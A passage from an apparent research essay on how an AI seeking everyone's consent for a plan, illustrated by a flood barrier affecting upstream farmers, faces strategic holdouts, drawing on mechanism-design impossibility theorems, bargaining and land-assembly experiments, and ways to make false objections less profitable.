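The farmer can also hold out without faking an objection. Suppose he would gain 10 from the barrier, but he signs a contract to pay his brother 100 if he ever consents for less than 60. He shows the AI the contract and admits that he would like to have the barrier. Consenting without payment would now leave him 90 worse off, so he will refuse. The AI can either pay him 60, which leaves the town with 40, or lose the barrier. If it pays, the farmer ends up with 70.

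He has told no lie, so a perfect lie detector would not expose him. Reading his mind to learn what the barrier was worth to him would not help the AI either, since he has already disclosed that. His refusal also fits the definition of a sincere objection, because with the contract in force, going ahead without payment would leave him worse off. It is still strategic, because he arranged the penalty himself to win a payment. To discover that, the AI would have to ask how and why he came to be in this position.

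The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in the 1950s. A government can stir up public opinion at home until making concessions abroad would be too damaging, or send delegates authorized to accept only certain terms. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, analyzed what happens when everyone in a group can do this. Their 2024 working paper of the same name mentions the Turkish president's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO, which observers saw as an attempt to win concessions from other members.

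In the model, three or more people divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, everyone announces the smallest share they will accept. Each announcement then becomes binding with a certain probability. If it does not, that person has found a loophole, such as new information that gives them an excuse to reconsider. Everyone sees whose commitments have held, and nobody has any private information when one person, chosen at random, proposes a division.

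Suppose three people are dividing 100 under unanimity, each commitment has an even chance of holding, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent. In one equilibrium, each person demands about 45. These demands add up to far more than 100, so the three can agree only if at least two of their commitments fail, which happens in half of all rounds. If exactly two fail, the person whose commitment held gets 45 and the others get 27 each. On average, the group loses about 9 of the 100 to delay. Nobody gains by demanding less, because a demand would have to fall to 27 or below to make agreement more likely, and a person can expect 27 from waiting for the next round anyway.

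An aggressive equilibrium like this always exists under unanimity. An efficient equilibrium, in which everyone demands an equal share and agrees immediately, can also exist, but only if commitments are reliable enough. If commitments often fail, a person is tempted to demand more, hoping that someone else will find a loophole and settle for less. With n people, each commitment must hold with a probability of at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)) for the efficient equilibrium to exist. That is about 63 per cent for three people, 92 per cent for ten and over 99 per cent for a hundred. Some delay is therefore almost unavoidable in a large group, unless commitments fail so often that they hardly matter.

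According to Miettinen and Vanberg, unanimity is "uniquely inefficient". Under every other rule in their model, even one that requires all but one person to agree, nobody makes an aggressive commitment and the group agrees at once. The proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so people compete to demand less. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's suggestion that a rule slightly short of unanimity can greatly reduce holding out.

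The result depends on how the model treats commitments and delay. Each commitment lasts one round and fails independently with the same probability. If rounds follow one another very quickly, an efficient equilibrium exists under unanimity for a group of any size, although the aggressive equilibrium also remains possible.

The model also assumes that the person whose consent the group does not need may get nothing but cannot end up worse off than under the status quo. Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that, in practice, dropping unanimity may allow decisions that hurt members who did not agree to them. In the flood example, an AI that needed the consent of all but one person could build the barrier over the objection of a farmer who really would lose 30, and pay him nothing.

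## Can any rule keep every veto, make honesty pay and lose no worthwhile action?

The losses in the last section came from particular ways of bargaining, such as raising an offer after a refusal. A better rule might avoid them, but it would have to meet four conditions at once. As before, participation must be voluntary, and the rule must work without an outside subsidy. The rule must also be efficient, meaning the AI acts if and only if the action does more good than harm in total. Finally, it must be incentive-compatible, meaning honesty is each person's best choice when the others are honest.

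With one upstream farmer, a fixed payment of 30 from the town meets all four demands. Two theorems, one about a pair of traders and one about large groups, show when no rule can meet all four.

### Two people and one sale

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only how likely the other's possible values are. The paper proves that no rule can meet all four demands if the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap.

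Suppose each person's value for an object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An efficient rule transfers the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. A buyer with a value of 61 could claim that it was 60. He would then get the object 60 per cent of the time, on the same terms as a buyer whose value really is 60, and would gain 1 more than that buyer each time he got it. To keep him honest, the rule must leave him about 0.6 better off on average than that buyer. The same reasoning applies between 60 and 59, and so on down to zero. When these differences are added up, a buyer with a value of 60 must gain 18 on average, and one with a value of 100 must gain 50. Economists call this gain an information rent, the extra benefit a rule must give a person so that lying would not leave him better off.

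Averaged over all possible values, the buyer's rent is about 16.7. The seller can exaggerate too, and needs another 16.7. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 16.7 for the two of them to share, so an outsider would have to put in as much again. In general, the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible is

∫ F(t)(1 − G(t)) dt,

where F(t) is the chance that the seller's value is below t, G(t) is the chance that the buyer's value is below t, and t runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest.

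The theorem covers haggling as well as rules that ask people for their values. Suppose people lie under some bargaining procedure. A mediator could ask for their true values, work out what each person would have said under that procedure, and carry out the result. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator would already be telling the most profitable lies for them. This argument, called the revelation principle, means that a designer cannot get around the theorem by letting people lie.

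Myerson and Satterthwaite also used a mild form of voluntary participation. Each person, knowing their own value but not the other's, must expect to do at least as well as they would without a deal. This condition would be harder to meet if people could veto after learning everything.

In the example, the best honest rule that needs no subsidy allows the sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get 84 per cent of the possible gain. A simple bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson gives the same average gain, even though the traders misstate their values. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a value of 50 offers about 42,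 so they miss a worthwhile deal.

The proof assumes that values can fall anywhere in their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 is then efficient, because both accept it in the only case where trade is worthwhile. Spreading even a little probability over the rest of the two ranges makes efficiency impossible again. The theorem also doesn't apply to the single farmer, because he never needs more than 30 and the town always gains 100, so the barrier should certainly go ahead.

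### Adding farmers upstream

Now suppose several farmers live upstream. Each independently has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, and the barrier is still worth 100 to the town. With two or three farmers, the barrier is always worth building, and the town can afford to pay each of them 30, for a total of 60 or 90.

With four farmers, the same payments would cost 120. The barrier is still worth building if even one farmer gains, since the total benefit is then 100 + 10 − 90 = 20. If all four lose, the total is −20. An efficient AI would therefore build in 15 cases out of 16 and refuse only when all four farmers report losses.

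If a farmer who would lose 30 reports his loss honestly, the barrier goes ahead unless the other three also report losses, so it goes ahead seven times in eight. His average loss is 30 × 7/8 = 26.25, and the AI must pay him at least that much on average to cover it.

A farmer who would gain 10 from the barrier can make the same claim. The barrier still goes ahead with probability 7/8, and he then collects 30 on top of his gain. Pretending is worth 40 × 7/8 = 35 to him, so he must end up with at least 35 if he is honest, and this is his information rent. If he is honest, the barrier is certain to go ahead and gives him 10, so the AI has to pay him the other 25.

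Each farmer is equally likely to be in either position, so the average payment is 25.625 per farmer, or 102.5 for all four. The town's average benefit is 100 × 15/16 = 93.75. Even if the town handed over everything it gained, the AI would be 8.75 short.

Whenever it builds the barrier, the AI could make these payments by giving 30 to each farmer who reports a loss and 25 to each who reports a gain. The town would then break even if all four farmers gained, and lose money in every other case where the AI built the barrier.

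| Farmers who gain | Chance | Total benefit of building | Payments to farmers | Town ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | −20 | Not built | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 20 | 115 | −15 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 60 | 110 | −10 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 140 | 100 | 0 |

Nobody has lied in any of these cases. The shortfall comes from the cost of making honesty worthwhile, which is high because a false claim is unlikely to stop the barrier.

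The AI can make lying riskier by leaving some worthwhile barriers unbuilt. Under the best rule that needs no subsidy, it builds whenever at least two farmers report a gain. If exactly one does, it holds a draw with a 65 per cent chance of building. Whenever the barrier goes ahead, the town pays 100, of which each farmer who reports a loss gets 30 and the others share the rest. When a farmer claims a loss, the barrier now goes ahead only 74 per cent of the time, which reduces the information rent from 35 to 29.75.

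The barrier goes ahead in 85 per cent of cases instead of 94 per cent, and the average total benefit falls from 61.25 to 59.5, an unavoidable loss of about 3 per cent. Nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo, although the town gives up its whole benefit. The rule works only if the AI abides by the draw. When the draw rules out the barrier, everyone could still agree to build it, but if the AI then built it, the farmers would again have reason to claim false losses.

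### Hundreds of people

The loss grows quickly with the size of the group. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them and these values are independent. They proved, under mild conditions, that the chance of an efficient yes approaches zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everyone knows from the start that yes is efficient.

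Suppose the town's benefit is 25 per farmer, so it is still 100 with four farmers. The average farmer loses 10, so the average net benefit is 15 per farmer. In a large group, the barrier is almost certain to be worth building. But one farmer's claim hardly affects the decision, so a farmer who gains can pretend to lose with almost no risk of stopping the barrier. To keep him honest, an AI that usually builds must pay him nearly as much as it pays a farmer who loses. The cost approaches 30 per farmer, which exceeds the town's benefit of 25.

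If k of the n farmers gain, the total benefit of building is 25n + 10k − 30(n − k). Because gains and losses are equally likely, the information rents average 40 for each farmer who loses when the barrier goes ahead, or 40(n − k) in total. The benefit covers the rents only if the difference between them, 80k − 45n, averages at least zero over the cases in which the AI builds, so on average at least nine-sixteenths of the farmers must gain in those cases.

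With four farmers, this does not restrict the rule much. In a large group, however, the share who gain is nearly always close to half. Under any rule that meets the other three demands, the barrier can be built at most about 26 per cent of the time with 100 farmers, and under 2 per cent of the time with 400.

*Concordance among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2010) describes the problem in terms of land. Without coercion, a buyer has to pay every owner close to the most that any owner's plot could be worth. Take-it-or-leave-it offers remove the reason to lie but not this cost. A project can therefore be worth far more than the land and still not be worth enough to pay every owner that much.

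Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that people who gain from a change understate their gains to avoid paying for it, and people who lose exaggerate their losses. The risk that a lie will stop a change they want restrains them, but this risk becomes negligible in a large group. Their own result allows people to have information about their neighbours, as long as it reveals little about people further away. It covers rules that depend only on the overall pattern of reports, not on who made them. In a large group, the outcome of any such rule hardly depends on what people report, so if some people would lose and everyone has a veto, almost nothing can change.

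Lehrer and Neeman cite research by Libecap and Wiggins on American oil fields, where several owners may be better off running a shared field as one unit. As late as 1975, owners had not fully combined as many as 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas, even though combining them was generally agreed to be efficient. This fits the theory, but the percentages alone don't show how much of the failure was due to private information rather than other obstacles to agreement.

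### What the ways out give up

The research agenda *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the two-person theorem as a practical choice about which demand to relax and how much to sacrifice by relaxing it. We can quantify that choice using the four-farmer example.

An AI with outside money can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which tie what each person ends up with to the total benefit, so that nobody can gain by distorting the decision. In the version that protects every farmer's veto, each farmer ends up with the amount by which his report raises the total benefit above what it would have been had he reported a loss of 30. A farmer who loses ends up with zero. If only one farmer gains, he ends up with 20, because the total benefit is 20, and had he reported a loss of 30, the AI would not have built and the total would have been zero.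 If others gain too, he ends up with 40.

The rule is therefore strategy-proof. When one farmer gains, the payments total 100, which the town can just cover. When two or more gain, the AI owes each farmer 30, or 120 in all, so it needs a subsidy of 20. This happens in 11 of the 16 cases, so the subsidy averages 13.75 across all 16. The AI could recover the money by charging the farmers, but that would leave some of them worse off than under the status quo. Under the corresponding payments in the two-person sale, the seller receives the buyer's value and the buyer pays only the seller's value, so the subsidy equals the entire gain from trade.

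Another possibility is to get people's agreement before they know how a plan will affect them. According to *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026), charges agreed at that stage can cover the deficit from efficient payments for a public project, as long as the project is worthwhile on average. In the flood example, a farmer who does not yet know how the water will settle has an even chance of getting 35 or nothing, so his expected gain is 17.5. If each of the four pays about 2.2 in advance, the fees cover the average shortfall of 8.75, and each still expects to gain about 15.

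But a farmer who then learns that he would lose from the barrier ends up 2.2 below the status quo. He would refuse the arrangement if he still could, so it works only if the earlier agreement binds him. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out the same weakness in a scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. The scheme is efficient and incentive-compatible and needs no subsidy, but people who already know their own values may expect to lose by taking part. Kominers and Weyl's concordance mechanism also gives up full protection for each individual.

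The remaining choice is to keep the veto, refuse subsidies and accept the loss of some worthwhile actions. Economists call the best rule under such limits a second-best mechanism. *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) develops one for buying land. Companies bid for all the plots together, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Each owner's share of that price is fixed in advance, and each owner names the least they would take. The sale goes through only if every owner's share covers their minimum.

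Like the fixed payments described earlier, this rule is strategy-proof, protects all the owners and needs no subsidy. *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2016) argues that, under some regularity conditions, no other type of rule with these properties produces a higher total benefit. But the rule can lose worthwhile sales when the shares do not match what the plots are worth to their owners. In the paper's example, the price is 12 for two plots worth 8 and 2 to their owners. Equal shares give each owner 6, so the first owner refuses. Shares of four-fifths and one-fifth would let the sale go ahead.

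Their computer simulation had nine owners with plots worth up to 20 each, and offers for the land that averaged about twice its total value. The rule captured only 41 per cent of the possible gains. When the approval of eight owners was enough for a sale, the figure rose to 79 per cent. However, the 41 per cent partly reflects badly chosen shares, because the simulation set them at random. With equal shares, an offer of 180 would have given every owner 20, enough to satisfy any of them.

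Shares are harder to choose when there are four farmers. If each gets an equal quarter of the town's 100, any farmer with a real loss will refuse, so the barrier goes ahead only when all four gain. The average total benefit is then 8.75. Giving 30 to three farmers and 10 to the fourth raises the average to 40, because only the fourth will ever refuse. Both are well below the 59.5 the AI could achieve with the draw. But the draw makes honesty the best choice only if the farmers expect each other to be honest and the AI has the odds right, while fixed payments need neither condition.

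Finding the best rule may itself be difficult. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks whether a computer can efficiently find the best strategy-proof rule that never uses chance, always respects the veto and balances the budget exactly. The question is open even for two people, each with a finite list of possible values.

### How far the theorems reach

The collapse in large groups depends on how costs grow. In the flood example, every additional farmer may need compensation, so the cost rises in proportion to the group. Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, studied public projects that cost the same however many people benefit. A warning siren would be one example. As the group grows, the best rule that respects voluntary participation approaches the efficient outcome, provided the efficient size of the project stays within a fixed limit.

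*Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) models a project that harms nobody but that some people may value at almost nothing. The most that a designer can collect from n people grows only in proportion to the square root of n, so a group a hundred times larger contributes about ten times as much. If the project's cost grows more slowly than this, a suitable rule comes close to full efficiency in a large group, but if it grows faster, the chance that the project goes ahead falls to zero. An AI seeking everyone's consent to a plan that might harm any of them is usually in the second situation.

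The theorems also assume that one person's value reveals nothing about another's. Lehrer and Neeman acknowledge work showing that, with even a slight correlation, a designer can implement almost any rule by having people bet on one another's values. They doubt this is practical in large groups, because the designer would need to know exactly how each person's preferences relate to their beliefs about particular other people.

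Both theorems also assume that a payment is worth the same to a person whatever else they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that a buyer and seller can sometimes trade efficiently, for example when their private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

The designer in these theorems knows how likely the possible values are, but nothing about the people actually present. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asked how much more a designer would need to know to meet all four demands with a strategy-proof rule. For n people, the designer knows enough if the largest possible total gain is known to be either zero or between (n − 1)/n of some figure and that figure.

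Suppose two neighbours are choosing among ways to settle a boundary dispute, and the AI knows that the best settlement is worth between 50 and 100 to them together. It can choose the settlement with the highest reported total gain and arrange payments so that each neighbour ends up with the total gain minus 50. Each then wants the AI to find the best settlement, so neither has a reason to lie. Neither ends up worse off, because the total gain is at least 50. If the total gain is 80, each neighbour ends up with 30, and the remaining 20 leaves the group. If no money may leave the group, the AI has to know the total gain exactly.

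The requirement gets stricter as the number of people grows. With the town and four farmers, the AI would need to know the total gain to within a fifth. The possible gains from building are 20, 60, 100 and 140, so it would have to know exactly how many farmers gain.

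## How much holding out do experiments and land sales show?

The theorems assume that people exploit their private information whenever doing so benefits them. Real people may be more honest or more stubborn, and it is hard to tell which because nobody can observe an owner's reservation value. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves. They tell a student that her plot is worth 70 points, pay her according to how she does, and see whether she turns down an offer of 80.

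### Dividing money under two voting rules

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that people bargain harder when each has a veto. They recruited 48 people at Oxford, half of whom voted by majority rule and half under unanimity. Groups of three had to divide £20. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked which proposal's vote would count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. Everyone played 15 times, in a new group each time.

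In the first round, 87 per cent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Part of this gap arises because a proposer needs two other votes under unanimity and only one under majority rule. But individual voters were also harder to please under unanimity. In theory, an offer of about 30 per cent is just good enough to accept under either rule. Voters refused 64 per cent of offers at that level under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. About nine in ten voters accepted offers above 31 per cent under either rule.

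Miller and Vanberg's explanation is that voters fear being left out under majority rule. In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of proposals under that rule gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each person at least 30 per cent.

Holding out earned little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow into a second round under unanimity, voters had refused an average of 28 per cent and then received offers averaging 32 per cent. Because the sum had shrunk, that was a rise from £5.60 to about £5.76. The group lost £2 whenever a first round failed. At the failure rates above, that wastes about 3 per cent of the money under unanimity and a little over 1 per cent under majority rule, before counting later rounds.

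All three players in this experiment knew that none of them would get anything without an agreement, so a refusal could not mislead anyone about what a voter needed. Piazolo and Vanberg added private information in a laboratory test of their own model, also published in 2025. They planned to offer the same person 20 points out of 100 under both unanimity and majority rule, in cases where that person's vote should decide the outcome. According to the model, if the talks were likely to continue after a refusal, everyone should refuse the 20 under unanimity, even someone who would keep only 10 without a deal. Under majority rule everyone should accept it, even someone who would keep 45.

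The results confirmed that people under unanimity had an incentive to vote no as a signal, and they reached agreement less often than under majority rule. The evidence on majority rule only partly matched the theory. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a veto encourages people to appear hard to satisfy, but it gives weaker support to the claim that majority rule makes them afraid to refuse.

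### Buying plots in the laboratory

In land experiments, one participant plays a buyer who needs several plots and the others play the owners. John Cadigan and several co-authors ran many of the early ones. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016), a review of that work, reports that sellers tend to demand more than their property is worth and usually profit from doing so. Bargaining therefore drags on even when delay is expensive. Cadigan and his co-authors found that charging for delay made sellers hold out less but left both sides with less money. Delay and failure became more common as the number of sellers grew.

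Holding out almost disappeared when the buyer could do without one of the owners. In one of the Cadigan experiments, the buyer faced three owners but needed only two plots, and each round of delay cost everyone 10 per cent. All 64 groups made a deal, taking 1.85 rounds on average. Parente and Winn used a similar arrangement with a single round of bargaining, and only 6 of 768 attempts failed.

*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) surveys ten experimental papers, including one by Collins and Isaac. On average, 9.8 per cent of attempts to assemble the land failed, but the rates ranged from zero to 59.4 per cent. Because the range is so wide, the average reflects the mix of experimental designs more than how people behave when they have a veto.

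Many of these designs also made holding out unusually attractive. In most of the experiments that Winn and McCarter reviewed, a seller earned nothing if she kept her plot, whereas a real owner who turns down an offer still has a house to live in. The experimental seller also paid a cost if she sold, so she could make money only by getting a price above that cost.

DeSantis and colleagues gave each seller a plot with a private value of between 100,000 and 150,000 units of the experiment's currency, which the seller kept if the plot went unsold. In the version without special taxes, a buyer negotiated with four owners. A research brief from the Mercatus Center reports that buyers acquired all four plots only half the time, and that the average holdout demanded 54,000 more than the plot was worth. That is more than the 50,000 range of possible values, though it was worth only a little over $3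 to the student. Some of the failures may have done no harm, because in roughly a fifth of cases the buyer's randomly drawn value would be less than the land was worth to its owners.

### When the buyer holds out

Winn and McCarter's own experiment was designed to show who causes the losses. It compared three sets of rules using 150 students, with 45 negotiations under each set. A buyer wanted two plots, each worth 50 to 100 points to its owner. The pair was worth 100 to 250 points to the buyer, who had no use for one plot alone. Each person knew only their own value. The buyer could make up to five rounds of private offers, and every round without a deal reduced everyone's earnings by 5 per cent. In about a third of the negotiations, the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, so the best result was no sale.

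Under the basic rules, either seller could block the purchase. A second version allowed compulsory purchase, which American law calls eminent domain. The buyer could force a reluctant seller to sell, and both then spent points trying to influence the price, as they might in court. In the third version, nobody could be forced to sell, but the buyer could turn to another owner, whose land was worth 80 per cent as much to him as the two plots together.

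The published paper, Winn and McCarter (2017), reports an average loss of 18.8 per cent of the available surplus without compulsory purchase, 19.4 per cent with it, and 10.1 per cent with the rival plot. The 2016 working paper has slightly different totals and breaks them down by cause.

| | Sellers can refuse | Compulsory purchase | Rival plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in rounds | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
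| Lost to delay | 15.0% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Lost because worthwhile sales failed | 2.7% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Lost because harmful sales went ahead | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Lost by buying the less worthwhile land | – | – | 2.2% |
| Spent on influencing the price | – | 13.7% | – |
| Total loss | 18.1% | 18.6% | 11.5% |

Compulsory purchase saved time but wasted about as much in other ways. Buyers forced at least one sale in 44 per cent of the negotiations. Each side then spent an average of about 16 points to influence a price that could vary by only 20, although theory predicted 5. Real disputes can be just as wasteful. Winn and McCarter mention that the city of Modesto, California, spent $180,000 on legal fees before buying a strip of land by compulsory purchase for $120,000.

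In an earlier experiment by Kitchens and Roomets, which DeSantis and colleagues describe, compulsory purchase did no better. Each buyer dealt with four sellers in turn, and everyone knew all the values. The buyer either made contracts that took effect only if all four sellers agreed, or could take a plot by paying a fixed court fee. Total gains under the two arrangements differed by only 1.5 per cent.

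The percentages in the table make the losses look small because the surplus includes the value of the land that sellers already owned. Winn and McCarter also calculated the share of the value at risk in each negotiation that participants secured. It was 46 per cent when sellers could refuse, 65 per cent with a rival plot and 69 per cent with compulsory purchase. The last figure makes compulsory purchase look better than it was, because the measure starts from the worst possible result, which in the price contest meant wasting nearly everything.

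Many of the losses came from buyers who offered too little. When sellers could refuse, first offers averaged 58.6 points, but Winn and McCarter calculate that the most profitable first offers would have averaged 75. Offers rose during the talks, but 60 per cent of final offers were still below the calculated figure. Of the sellers who turned down at least one offer, only 22.6 per cent turned down one worth more than their plot, and those offers exceeded the plot's value by an average of 8.4 points. Of the 32 worthwhile sales, 9 failed, and in 4 of those no seller had refused a profitable offer. Winn and McCarter conclude that "buyer holdout" was more common than seller holdout.

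The two rates are not directly comparable. The benchmark for buyers is the best offer to make when there is only one chance, and a buyer with five rounds may have good reason to start lower. Low offers also hide some of the sellers' holding out. If a seller's plot is worth 80 to her and she has decided to refuse anything below 95, she will refuse an offer of 70, but so would a sincere seller. The figure of 22.6 per cent therefore probably understates the share of sellers who were prepared to hold out.

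Even so, much of the delay did not depend on bluffing. Winn and McCarter simulated negotiations in which sellers never held out and buyers knew it, and these still took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 4.2 in the laboratory. A buyer who doesn't know what the sellers need takes time to find out, and in a third of cases no price would have suited everybody. Bargaining behaviour mattered more when a sale was worthwhile. Those negotiations took 3.75 rounds in the laboratory and between two and three in the simulation. The total cost of the delay also depends on the 5 per cent charge per round, which the experimenters chose.

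Some sellers used their veto too little. When the land was worth more to the sellers than to the buyer, a third of negotiations still ended in a sale. Sellers accepted less than their plots were worth to them, probably to avoid the cost of further delay. A veto protects people less well when holding out costs them money.

Ali's experiment with language models also shows a proposer causing deals to fail. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative at risk of losing began by asking for a plan that would benefit every group. The proposer usually ignored the request. In one game, the requested plan would have given the three groups 51, 58 and 60 points, compared with 41, 42 and 42 if the vote failed. The proposer offered 77, 33 and 71 instead, and the second group's representative vetoed it. Someone who saw only the votes would blame her for the failure.

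Only 6 of the 60 games included a vote on a plan that helped everyone. When proposers could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31, about what random choice would have produced. The results are limited evidence about people, but they are a reason to check what objectors were offered before concluding that they held out.

### What a higher price can reveal

Outside the laboratory, economists look for signs of holding out in the prices that developers pay. Cunningham (2013) studied land assembly in Seattle, and Brooks and Lutz studied it in Los Angeles. Such studies compare the prices of plots that developers combine with those of similar plots that they don't. If owners hold out successfully, developers should pay a premium for the land they combine.

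A premium can also arise when every owner is sincere. Suppose similar houses on a street usually sell for 100, and a developer pays 130 each for two of them. One owner would have accepted 105 but held out for more. The other had lived there for forty years and would not have sold for less than 130. Both sales appear in the records with a premium of 30, although the first owner gained 25 and the second gained nothing.

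Many owners are probably like the second one. Nadler and Diamond point out that a homeowner who has not put her house on the market values it above the market price, since otherwise she would have sold it. Ordinary sales involve people who have decided to move, while a developer who needs a particular street must also buy from people who want to stay. The difference between the two sets of prices therefore reflects both bargaining and how much the owners value their homes. Researchers can adjust for a house's size and location, but not for its owner's attachment to it.

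Sale records also leave out the worst cases. If an owner asks for so much that the developer gives up, there is no sale and no premium to measure. Cunningham adds that owners may be unsure how much the combined land is worth to the developer, which could make the problem worse. An owner who overestimates that value might ask for too much and lose a deal she wanted.

Prices under compulsory purchase do not establish how much owners hold out either, because owners cannot refuse the sale and the price depends partly on how well each side argues its case. According to Winn and McCarter, Munch found in 1976 that these prices ranged from 28 per cent below her estimate of market value to more than 100 per cent above it.

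### Having to say something false

In most land experiments, a seller can hold out by clicking a "reject" button, without saying anything false. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem While Preserving Property Rights* (Schäfer, 2017) tested whether people behave differently if they have to lie to somebody. In the experiment, two people could each block a political reform worth 100 points. Each had an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing from the reform and a 20 per cent chance of losing 80 points, and only they knew which.

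If both players claimed to lose nothing, the reform went ahead and they received 50 each. If only one claimed to lose 80, that player received 80 and the other received 20. If both claimed to lose 80, there was no reform and neither got anything. A player with no real loss could therefore gain 30 by feigning one if the other claimed no loss, but would give up 20 if the other claimed to lose 80.

The players first exchanged short introductions, mostly about their ages and hobbies. In the first game, they chose whether to demand compensation. The second game had the same payoffs and a new partner, but the players had to send that partner one of two messages, either that the reform cost them nothing or that it cost them 80.

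Schäfer recruited 88 people, mostly students, and excluded four who had recognized their partners. Of the 66 who would lose nothing from the reform, 38 were honest in the first game and 51 in the second. Seventeen people switched from a false claim to an honest one, and four switched the other way. The players achieved 77 per cent of the possible gains in the first game and 93 per cent in the second.

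Honesty in the first game was close to what self-interest predicts. For the loss of 80 that Schäfer used, his formula predicts that 50 per cent would be honest, and 58 per cent were. His stated prediction of 25 per cent assumes a loss of 90. The increase in honesty in the second game is more interesting, but everyone played the games in the same order, so practice or further thought may explain some of it. Some players with a real loss of 80 claimed to lose nothing, which could only hurt them. They may have made mistakes, wanted to look fair, or thought the reform was good in itself.

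A dislike of lying can matter without being overwhelming. By Schäfer's formula, if lying felt as bad as losing 20 points, honesty would be each player's best choice in this game as long as the others were honest. The dislike would have to be stronger if more money were at stake, or if a false claim were less likely to stop the reform.

Schäfer chose this design partly because of earlier experiments by Valley, McGinn and their colleagues, in which a buyer and a seller with private values traded by naming prices, as in the Chatterjee and Samuelson game. Traders who could not communicate achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gains, close to the theoretical maximum of 84 per cent. Anonymous written messages made little difference (77 per cent), but talking face to face raised the figure to 94 per cent. In a similar experiment where the traders knew who they were dealing with, those who could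 communicate, in writing or in person, achieved 98 per cent. Knowing the other trader's identity may therefore matter more than the form of the conversation, although people who can recognize each other may also fear trouble afterwards.

Conversation has not always removed the problem. Schäfer reports that Hoffman and Spitzer had groups of 2 to 20 people negotiate face to face. The groups achieved nearly all the possible gains when everyone knew the values, but not when the values were private. He also cites a study by Palfrey and colleagues in which groups discussed a shared project in writing and did no better than the theoretical limits allow.

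### From small groups to very large ones

Most of these experiments used groups of three to five people, whereas an AI might need the consent of thousands or millions. Among that many people, somebody would almost certainly feign an objection even if very few were inclined to, just as somebody nearly always sincerely objects to a large enough project.

The laboratory rates are a poor guide to how many people would hold out in such a group. Sellers in these experiments deal directly with a buyer who may improve the offer. People who expect the AI to ignore individual refusals would have less reason to bluff. If they expect it to answer each refusal with a better offer, they might bluff more often than the students did, because each false claim would carry less risk of stopping the plan. People might also feel less guilty about misleading an AI than a person who has just told them about her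 hobbies, but none of these experiments tested that.

An AI might not bargain like the buyers in the land experiments, who had a reason to make low offers because they kept whatever they didn't pay out. An AI with no such stake could avoid some of the delay by offering enough at the start. But it would still have to find out how much was enough, which accounted for much of the delay even in the simulations without bluffing.

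Questions about values are harder to study this way. The student and the experimenter both know that the student's plot is worth exactly 70 points. But someone who objects to flooding a family burial ground may have no price in mind, and her refusal to name one doesn't show that she is bargaining. She may also want the plan changed rather than money, whereas sellers in the land experiments could hold out only for a higher price.

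Even in the laboratory, researchers can mistake a principled refusal for a tactical one. Miller and Vanberg's voters would have been better off with 28 per cent of the money than with nothing, but some of them may have refused because they thought the division unfair. Their refusals look strategic if only money counts, but a voter who cares enough about fairness to prefer no deal is sincere by her own values.

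## What makes false objections less profitable while leaving people a veto?

An AI that cannot tell a feigned objection from a sincere one can still change what people gain by objecting. It can refuse to improve its offer, improve it only some of the time, limit how many objections it will reward, or charge people for what they claim. Most of these methods weaken the veto, and all have drawbacks.

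### Refusing to raise the offer

The AI could propose the flood barrier without ever offering payment and treat any no as final. This is the single, final vote described earlier, so everyone keeps a veto and a false no earns nothing. But the average total benefit is only 55, compared with 90 if the AI paid 30 to everyone who objected. With four farmers, the plan would pass only one time in sixteen.

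The policy is also hard to maintain, because once only farmers with real losses refuse, the AI has good reason to pay them, which makes bluffing worthwhile again. Even if the AI never pays, the town could privately pay the farmer to change his answer. The AI could ignore any consent that someone had paid for, but that would also rule out honest deals in which those who gain compensate those who lose.

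An objector may also have noticed a real flaw in the plan, so the AI could collect complaints before it settles on a proposal. But if complaints can change the proposal, people again have a reason to exaggerate them.

### Raising it some of the time

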